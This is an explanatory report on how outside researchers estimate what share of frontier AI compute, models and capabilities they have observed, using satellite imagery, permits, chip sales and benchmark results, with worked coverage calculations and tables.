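# Estimating how much of frontier AI an outside observer has seen

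## What outsiders can see, and what a coverage figure means

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date, including any that only their developers can use. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, build these systems and run them on specialised chips in very large data centres. No company publishes a full inventory of its sites, chips and models, so outside researchers assemble records from satellite images, building permits, sales figures and test results. They then have to judge how much those records leave out without a complete list to check against.

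### The observers

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI's physical infrastructure. Its database of 96 AI data centres draws on satellite imagery, permits and company disclosures, and in related datasets it estimates who owns the world's AI chips and which developers use them. But developers often rent their computing power, and the terms for a particular building rarely become public, even when the site itself is well measured.

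METR, a non-profit, measures what AI models can do. Its best-known figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human expert would need) at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. The May 2026 version names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement.

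What METR can test depends largely on access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023, twelve of which came from partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Those models are open-weight, so anyone can download and inspect their trained parameters. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service, if at all. METR sometimes tests closed models on its own once they are on sale, but before release it needs an invitation.

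Governments have their own testers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, with an emphasis on hacking, chemistry, biology and the skills a model would need to escape human control. The public has seen only part of this work because, before that report, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Benchmark organisations such as the ARC Prize Foundation maintain fixed sets of problems and score whichever models they can access.

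Some outsiders see much more than others. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Readers of such work see less than its writers do. When METR later examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

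### Where something can go missing

Between the chips in a building and the score on a chart, an observer can lose sight of something at five points.

In the *Methodology* for its data-centre database, Epoch AI expects to miss some sites that are too obscure for news, rumour or existing databases, and worries that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a great deal. Its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about while looking for Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, so there are probably other large sites they have not found. Some AI data centres are also hard to recognise from above. Researchers identify them largely by their outdoor cooling equipment, but Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of chips.

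A company can also train a model and tell nobody. During an eleven-week investigation in 2026, METR learned of an unreleased Anthropic model dating back to 2022, according to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Outsiders can know that a model exists without being able to use it. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the journalist Shakeel Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, relayed a report that the government would approve access one customer at a time. METR's list includes a report on GPT-5.6 Sol from that same week, marked as a partnership, so at least one outside tester had access while nearly everyone else did not.

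A tester can also have access to a model without seeing everything it can do. Test results depend on prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning, and evaluators use the term elicitation for the work of drawing out a model's abilities with these. A tester who does this badly will underestimate the model, and AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do.

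Finally, the test may be too easy. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures, so it needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66 as a result, the newsletter Understanding AI reported. METR now calls any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The problem recurs because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes.

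All five failures push the same way. They make the record smaller, or the recorded ability weaker, than the truth.

### Coverage, by number and by size

Coverage is the part of a defined whole that an observer has recorded, as a share of that whole:

coverage = observed ÷ total

Both terms can be a count of items or a total of their sizes, and the two versions can differ greatly. For data centres, size usually means computing capacity, and AI chips differ too much for a count of chips to measure it. Researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Amazon's Trainium2 chip reaches 1,299 trillion and so counts as 0.66 H100e, while Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5.

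The two kinds of coverage can differ widely, as a hypothetical example with ten sites shows. One observer relies on press reports and finds only the two giant sites. Another searches permit databases and finds every site except the largest, which is in a county that doesn't put permits online.

| Site | Capacity (thousand H100e) | Press list | Permit list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | recorded | missing |
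| B | 200 | recorded | recorded |
| C | 100 | missing | recorded |
| D | 80 | missing | recorded |
| E | 60 | missing | recorded |
| F | 50 | missing | recorded |
| G | 40 | missing | recorded |
| H | 30 | missing | recorded |
| I | 25 | missing | recorded |
| J | 15 | missing | recorded |
| Total capacity | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Coverage by number | | 2 of 10 = 20% | 9 of 10 = 90% |
| Coverage by capacity | | 60% | 60% |
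| Largest site on the list | | 400 | 200 |

The permit list looks far better by number, but the lists tie by capacity. Similarly, in 2025, the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held roughly as large a share of world capacity as Epoch AI's older list of more than 500 clusters had held some months before.

Another weakness of coverage by number is that it depends on what counts as one item. Epoch treats buildings with a shared owner or operator as a single data centre if they are close together, with 10 kilometres as a rule of thumb. Counting site A as four separate buildings would raise the press list's coverage by number from 20% to 38% (5 of 13) without any new discoveries, while coverage by capacity would stay at 60%.

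A coverage figure depends on how capacity is measured. The largest site in Epoch's data by electrical power is the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, but by H100e that campus ranks third, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas. The figure also depends on which total is used as the denominator. "All AI chips sold" is a much larger total than "chips that frontier developers use", and what belongs in the second is debatable. When Amazon or Microsoft runs a developer's model for its own customers, Epoch has to decide whose computing that is, and it estimates that the decision could change its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25%.

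H100e measures a rate, what the chips could do each second at their theoretical peak. Training compute is an amount: the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that went into training a model. A site of 100,000 H100e that trains for 90 days at 40% of its peak performs

100,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Outsiders have much less of this information for closed models, especially recent ones, as Epoch AI staff said in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

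Since nobody knows the total, a coverage figure should come with a range. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, so even a well-calibrated estimator will miss one time in ten. Suppose the holder of the permit list puts the total at 1,000 thousand H100e, with a 90% interval from 800 to 1,500. Coverage is then 60% (600 ÷ 1,000), with an interval from 40% (600 ÷ 1,500) to 75% (600 ÷ 800). The range is lopsided because the uncertain number is the denominator. It also reflects only the uncertainties the estimator thought to include.

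### Why capability calls for a gap

Compute can be added across sites, so it makes sense to report a share of the total. Two sites with 100,000 H100e each have 200,000 together. Capability can't be added this way, and two models that can each handle two-hour tasks do not make a model that can handle four-hour tasks. METR similarly treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

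The capability frontier is set by the single most capable model, so the useful figure is the gap between that model and the best one an observer has tested, however many weaker models the observer missed. If measurements were perfect, the observer could only underestimate the frontier, because the best item on a partial list can't beat the best item overall. Real measurements are noisy, and the model or site at the top of a noisy list tends to be overestimated, which offsets a little of the shortfall.

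The invented table has a maximum in it as well. With nine sites out of ten, the permit list puts the largest data centre at half its true size. For quantities that grow by doubling, the gap converts into time:

gap in months = doubling time × log2(true maximum ÷ observed maximum)

The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The permit list is off by a factor of two, or one doubling, so it is about seven months behind. The press list is up to date, though it has only two sites. Epoch relies on this difference in its real data. It believes it has most of the record-holding sites since 2024, even though it estimated in March 2026 that it covered only about a quarter of world capacity. It also thinks it is probably missing at least one record-holder, perhaps abroad, because its search has concentrated on the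 United States.

For models, the nearest thing to a common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on the same line. In the current version,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the index gives the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 145 should get 48% and a model at 150 should get 72%. Far from the difficulty level the curve flattens. Two models that both score near 100%, or both near 0%, look alike however far apart they are.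 Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, Epoch can rank models that never sat the same test.

The index has no natural zero. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the difference would still be 20 points, but the ratio would be 1.67 instead of 1.15, so it makes no sense to say that an observer has seen "90% of frontier capability". Differences also need care. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions set the spacing, so ten points at one end of the scale may not be the same step in ability as ten points at the other.

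A lead is easier to grasp in months than in points, and AISI's trends report uses months for the lead of closed models over open ones. But converting points to months requires an assumption about how fast the frontier rises. A hidden model five points above the best tested one is four months ahead if the frontier rises 15 points a year, and two months ahead if it rises 30.

Task length is the most concrete unit, but it holds only for the kind of task measured. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. Its uncertainty intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because different models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but METR sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

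### Why shares from different stages do not multiply

Suppose an observer has recorded 60% of the compute, can use 50% of the models, and gets each model to 80% of its best possible score. The product of these percentages, 24%, is not a share of frontier AI or of anything else, because they are shares of different things (chips, models and test points).

Coverage shares can be multiplied when each is a share of what the previous stage covered. An observer who has recorded 60% of all sites and measured half of those has measured 30% of all sites. The stages of AI observation rarely nest in this way. Suppose ten models were each trained at a different site, and an observer has recorded six of the sites and can use five of the models. Multiplying 60% by 50% gives three models for which the observer has both the site and the access, but the true number could be anything from one to five. It is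 five if every usable model came from a recorded site. It is at least one because only four models came from unrecorded sites, and the observer can use five.

The product is correct when the two kinds of sighting are independent, and there is little reason to expect that they are. A famous company attracts attention to both its buildings and its models, which raises the overlap. Chinese open-weight models lower it, because anyone can download them but Epoch's database consists mostly of sites in the United States. Even a valid product doesn't measure how far ahead the best system is. If an observer has thoroughly tested nine systems out of ten and the tenth is the best, it could be ahead of the others by any amount.

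## Measuring one data centre or one company's chips from outside

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, which a data centre has to remove. The cooling equipment is bulky and usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. So when nobody has disclosed what a building contains, Epoch AI counts the cooling units, works out how much computing equipment they could cool, and infers how many chips the building could run.

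### Finding and dating a site

The first lead on a data centre usually comes from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or somebody else's database. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers at Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they already knew what an Amazon site in Indiana looked like.

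Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation. They aren't always visible from outside, because substations in hot, dry countries may be indoors and water-cooled chillers generally are, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

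Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are too coarse to show fans, but they arrive often enough to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. The opening date is usually a judgement. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the first building's opening to April 2024 because by then the roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around the building had looked finished for five. At Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, snow in some of the fan openings suggested that those chillers were off, according to site notes in a copy of Epoch's data that Globaïa (2026) published.

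Permits provide some of the information missing from the images. Backup generators burn diesel, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the power of each. The generators' total power often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest sites it increasingly falls well short, so Epoch AI checks it against other evidence. Permits also record plans, which can change. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin.

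### From fans to megawatts

To turn a photograph of cooling units into a power figure, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. Then

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

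IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to its IT power. The default peak PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, so it should be between 1 and the peak PUE.

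One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these the model predicts 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

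The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both are nominal ratings. The amount of heat a flow of water carries away depends on how far the water cools, and the standard conversion assumes a drop of 10 °F (5.6 °C). Epoch AI says real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The permit therefore confirms that the model can estimate a rating from the fans, but not that it can estimate IT power from the rating.

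At Omaha, dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of at most 1.2 leaves at least 175 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI lists each building at 79 MW. Spare towers could explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* covers a similar site in Iowa, also with seven towers and 79 MW per building, where the researchers took vapour from five of the seven towers as a sign that a building was running close to full capacity. But five towers are rated at 150 MW combined, still nearly double the listed figure. The rest of the gap might be because the water cools by less than 10 °F. Another tracker, Cleanview's *Omaha*, lists the first building at 87 MW, which supports the lower figure, though it may draw on the same documents as Epoch AI.

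Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* uses the same 79 MW per building for another Nebraska site. Across the three sites, that figure applies to nine operating buildings, or 711 MW. If each building's error were independent, the errors would partly cancel, and the percentage error on the total would be about a third of that on one building. But if the 79 MW figure is wrong, the estimates for all nine buildings are wrong in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel.

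### From megawatts to chips

If the type of chip is known, the rest is division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. By Epoch AI's power figures for company fleets, one megawatt supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, 750 if they are Amazon's Trainium2, and 1,210 if they are Nvidia's GB200.

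Usually the chip type is unknown too. Epoch AI then looks up which chips the owner was buying and assumes they went into service a quarter after they were sold. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own AI chip, the TPU. This guess can matter more than the power estimate. Two operating buildings at Omaha each have 79 MW, but Epoch AI puts the one that opened in 2024 at about 40,000 H100e and the one that opened in 2026 at about 111,000, because it assumes newer chips in the second. It expects a fifth building with the same power to hold about 400,000 H100e in 2028.

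Corrections can be just as large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 H100 equivalents to 53,000. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch now thought that most of the chips it had counted as Huawei Ascend 910Cs were instead a mix that included more than 80,000 of Nvidia's weaker H20s.

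Two Google buildings show a smaller discrepancy. Both have 79 MW and an estimated opening date of 19 November 2024, but Epoch AI gives the one in Council Bluffs 68,000 H100e and the one in Omaha 48,000. The two site entries are a month apart, so a revision to the chip assumptions may explain the difference.

When a company discloses its chip count, Epoch AI can calculate power from chips instead of chips from power, and it trusts this more than the cooling model. Its figures for the chips that SpaceXAI and Amazon own come partly from its estimates of their data centres, so using them to estimate those data centres could be circular. Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only the parts of the figures that don't depend on its data centre estimates.

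### How accurate the site estimates are

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, Epoch had a reference value, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, and the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch's wider analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For a site listed at 100 MW, that means a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside the range of 71 to 140 MW.

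This record overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, and a model naturally fits the cases used to adjust it. Many of the reference values are also estimates. The sites with reference values are those where a company shared information or a local government put its files online, so the errors could well be larger at a site in China where neither has happened.

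A fairer test is a site where better information arrives after the estimate. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, comes close. Elon Musk, who runs the company, claimed in January 2026 that it had a capacity of 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI found only 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX later disclosed a combined capacity of about 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and 2 at the end of March. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists the older site at 340 MW, which leaves roughly 660 MW for Colossus 2 ten weeks after Musk's claim. Musk's figure was therefore too high, though this doesn't prove that 350 MW was right in January.

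By June, the power estimates for Colossus 2 were much closer together. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* derives about 830 MW from a SpaceX filing, 850 MW from the cooling equipment and 900 MW from the gas turbines. Epoch AI had six sources for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas. Their figures for total facility power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW.

### Where the method breaks down

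The model's worst known failure came when Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for evaporative towers. The model then estimated the building's power at 1.5 GW, and the researchers suspected a mistake because that was implausible for a building of its size. If the same mistake had inflated the estimate by only 30%, they might not have noticed it.

Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no visible fans to count. Estimates for Amazon, one of the largest builders in the industry, therefore have to rely on permits, company statements and chip counts. Epoch expects this building design to become less viable as chips draw more power per square metre.

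Even when cooling equipment is visible, it can be a poor guide to how many chips a company runs at a site. SpaceXAI is one of several tenants in a shared building in Atlanta, so the rooftop cooling is weak evidence of its share. In Melbourne, the Australian company Firmus has installed more cooling than its announced 18,400 chips need. In both cases Epoch AI used disclosed chip numbers instead, according to site notes republished by Globaïa. Chips may also sit idle. Average power use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, so even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would overstate its actual use.

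In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The report from the Federation of American Scientists, whose author had worked on Epoch's project, replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Evidence supports both positions. Satellite images of Colossus 2 showed that a claim about its power was exaggerated, while at Wuhu a nearly constant power estimate was compatible with two very different amounts of compute.

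### Estimating a company's whole fleet

OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their computing, often on undisclosed terms, so Epoch AI estimates their totals from electrical power or from money.

OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It runs mostly on Nvidia chips and rents them on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier. If H100s made up 60% of those sales by power, Epoch AI counts 60% of OpenAI's new capacity as H100s.

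The gigawatts OpenAI disclosed could refer to IT power or to the power of the whole facility. Epoch gives IT power a 90% chance. If the figure is for the whole facility, IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After allowing for this, for rounding and for possible errors in the disclosure, the model gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

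The other route starts from OpenAI's reported bill for cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending was growing fast, Epoch AI first has to estimate the annual rate that OpenAI had reached by the end of each year. Then

H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

The spending model gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. This is only 6% below the power model's estimate. For the end of 2024, the spending model gives 506,000, about 32% above the power model's 384,000. Epoch prefers the power model because it needs fewer assumptions.

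The evidence for Anthropic is poorer. The power figure of 1.4 GW for the end of 2025 comes from a leaked memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI, as a rival, has reasons to make Anthropic look small. Epoch AI therefore allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that Trainium2 chips use about half of Anthropic's power and estimates 1.19 million H100e, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

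According to the memo, Anthropic had about 75% as much power as OpenAI. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent. Epoch lists several possible reasons, including cheaper chips, different accounting and growth concentrated late in the year.

A rough calculation suggests that timing and cheap chips could explain most of the gap. At $1.30 per H100e-hour, near the bottom of the 2025 price range that Epoch cites, 1.19 million H100e would cost about $13.5 billion a year. Epoch estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the start of 2025. If that rate grew exponentially to $13.5 billion over the year, the total for the year would be about $7.5 billion, within Epoch's 20% margin of error for the reported $6.8 billion. So the 42% and the 75% can both be right, since one describes the whole year and the other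 its last day.

The width of the interval depends heavily on what each company has made public. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Million H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's power estimate |
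| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company filings and two large sites |

Google and Meta own their chips but also use them for advertising and other products, so Epoch has to guess how much goes to their AI labs. It calls its estimate of the Meta share "vibe-sy". The intervals around its estimates reflect its judgement of the inputs. Epoch reports no case where it could check an estimate of OpenAI's or Anthropic's total chips against a true count.

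### What it means when two methods agree

Without a true count, agreement between the power and spending estimates is the main check on OpenAI's figure. How much it is worth depends on whether the two methods could be wrong together. Let T be the true size of the fleet, c an error that both methods share, and a and b the errors peculiar to each:

power estimate = T + c + a

spending estimate = T + c + b

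The difference between the estimates is a − b. The shared error has cancelled out, so even perfect agreement reveals nothing about it.

The two calculations probably share some sources of error. Both rest on figures that originated with OpenAI or its suppliers, and both may leave out the computers that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. The calculations may also have influenced each other. Epoch AI prefers to read OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because the alternative implies a "surprisingly low" fleet of just over 1 million H100e. If that fleet seemed low because spending pointed to a larger one, the two estimates agree partly because the spending figures influenced how Epoch AI read the power figures.

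The two estimates don't share all their errors, though. A mistake about rental prices wouldn't affect the power estimate, and a mistake about how much power a server needs would hardly affect the spending estimate. If the two estimates agree, a large mistake of either kind is less likely.

Even so, the close match for 2025 involved some luck or some shared error. If the errors were independent and the intervals accurate, two estimates this uncertain would come within 6% of each other only about one time in six. A gap as large as the one for 2024 would occur about four times in ten, so that mismatch is no sign that either method failed.

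Evidence from another party is a better way to catch a shared error. Nvidia's annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. The disclosure is consistent with a very large fleet of chips but too vague to test a particular number.

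The evidence for Anthropic is more solid. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus, which was widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. An Amazon site in Mississippi may add up to 200,000 more. Epoch also used the Indiana campus to set the Trainium2 share in its model, so the campus can't independently confirm that share. But it does give a minimum for Anthropic's total that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo and excludes the Nvidia and Google chips Anthropic also rents.

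## The share of the world's AI compute that is on public record

Few companies disclose where all their AI chips are, but the companies that sell the chips report revenue every quarter. Dividing that revenue by the price of a chip gives a rough count of the chips sold worldwide, which can serve as the total in a coverage figure:

coverage = capacity at recorded sites ÷ capacity of all chips sold

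With this ratio method, researchers can judge how much they are missing without finding the missing sites. But the total is also an estimate, so an error in it changes the coverage figure even when the list of sites stays the same.

### Building the total from chip sales

Nvidia sells the majority of the world's AI chips. For each type of Nvidia chip, Epoch AI calculates

chips sold = computing revenue × hardware share × that chip's share of sales ÷ average price

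Nvidia reported $102.3 billion in computing revenue for the year to January 2025. This figure covers chips and servers but leaves out most networking equipment. The researchers count only the hardware share, roughly 95 to 99%, to exclude software and cloud services. Nvidia doesn't consistently break its sales down by chip, so the researchers infer each chip's share largely from what executives say on earnings calls. They take prices from press reports and analysts.

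Take the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. It had about 13% of sales at roughly $12,200 each:

$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.13 ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.06 million chips

Reuters reported an analysts' estimate of about 1 million H20s for 2024. This is close to the calculated figure, but the price used in the calculation came partly from the same report, so the match is only weak evidence that the figure is right.

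An estimate of compute from revenue depends heavily on each chip's share of sales, because a dollar buys much more computing power with some chips than with others. A billion dollars buys about 36,000 H100s at $28,000 each, or 36,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The same amount buys about 68,000 H100e in GB200s at $37,000 each, but only 12,000 H100e in H20s, which have about a seventh of the H100's computing power. The estimate can therefore be far off even when the revenue figure is exact.

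Epoch AI's model can be partly checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Both figures exclude China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If every Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, the model's total is about 10.7 million H100e and Huang's is 11.5 million. The model is therefore 7% low overall, with its high Hopper estimate partly offsetting its low Blackwell estimate. Epoch AI raised the Hopper prices in its model partly because of Huang's statement, so the Hopper figure isn't an independent prediction.

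Google's TPUs need a longer chain of estimates. Google buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for 2024. About 65 to 70% of that was for custom chips, and Meta accounted for about $1 billion, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google. Neither company publishes a price, so Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin:

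price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

The plausible range for the margin is 50 to 65%. At 50% the price is twice the manufacturing cost, and at 65% it is almost three times. Raising the assumed margin from 50% to 65% cuts the estimated number of chips by 30%.

The largest known error was in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that there were 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. The estimate had relied partly on satellite evidence from two Amazon campuses, which appeared to hold a little over 1 million of the chips. That was 41% of the estimated total but 74% of the disclosed one. The estimate was also partly circular, because scaling up from recorded sites to a total requires assuming what share of the chips those sites hold, and the same share then reappears as "coverage".

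There is even less evidence on Huawei. Estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). This uncertainty hardly affects the world total, because Epoch AI puts Huawei at 530,000 H100e in a year when all the sellers it tracks together sold more than 10 million. It would matter much more to an estimate for China alone.

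In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Adding up the estimates for many chips reduces the uncertainty if their errors are independent, but not if, say, the analysts behind many of the prices all err in the same direction. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the published total was just over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. By May it was around 20 million.

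### Four checks on one dataset

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed published use of the ratio method in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful system at the time. They estimated that their data covered 10 to 20% of the world's capacity in such systems, and they checked the estimate in four ways.

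They began with chip production. The last column recalculates coverage from the counts beside it.

| Chip | Estimated production to end of 2024 | Recorded | Printed coverage | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% | 18–33% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% | 8–16% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | none | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% | under 1% |
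| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% | under 2.4% |
| All chips | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–13% | 9–13% |

The paper's printed range for the H100, 20 to 37%, does not match its own counts, since 830,000 chips is 18% of 4.5 million and 33% of 2.5 million. The printed range would fit about 913,000 chips, so perhaps it is left over from an earlier count. Epoch AI's documentation for the dataset repeats the range. The error does not change the overall figure of about 10%.

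Huang's disclosure also undermines the upper production estimate. Pilz and colleagues reached 4.5 million by assuming that Nvidia made about a million H100s a quarter during 2024. If Nvidia had shipped only about 4 million Hoppers outside China by October 2025, 4.5 million is too high for the end of 2024. If the ceiling is 4 million, coverage of these chips was at least 21%.

Coverage varies between chips partly because some companies gain more from publicity. Nvidia and AMD want to attract customers, so they benefit when successful projects are publicized. Google mostly uses its TPUs itself and has little reason to describe more than a few large systems. The poor coverage of TPUs lowers the average a lot because they make up 31 to 42% of the total number of chips. But many TPUs are small and cheap, so coverage by computing capacity was probably somewhat higher than 10%.

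The second check was against the number of chips that large companies reportedly owned:

| Company | Chips reportedly owned | Recorded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google (H100s only) | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | none | 0% |
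| Amazon (H100s only) | 200,000 | none | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | none | 0% |
| Total | 2.09–2.47 million | 340,000 | 14–16% |

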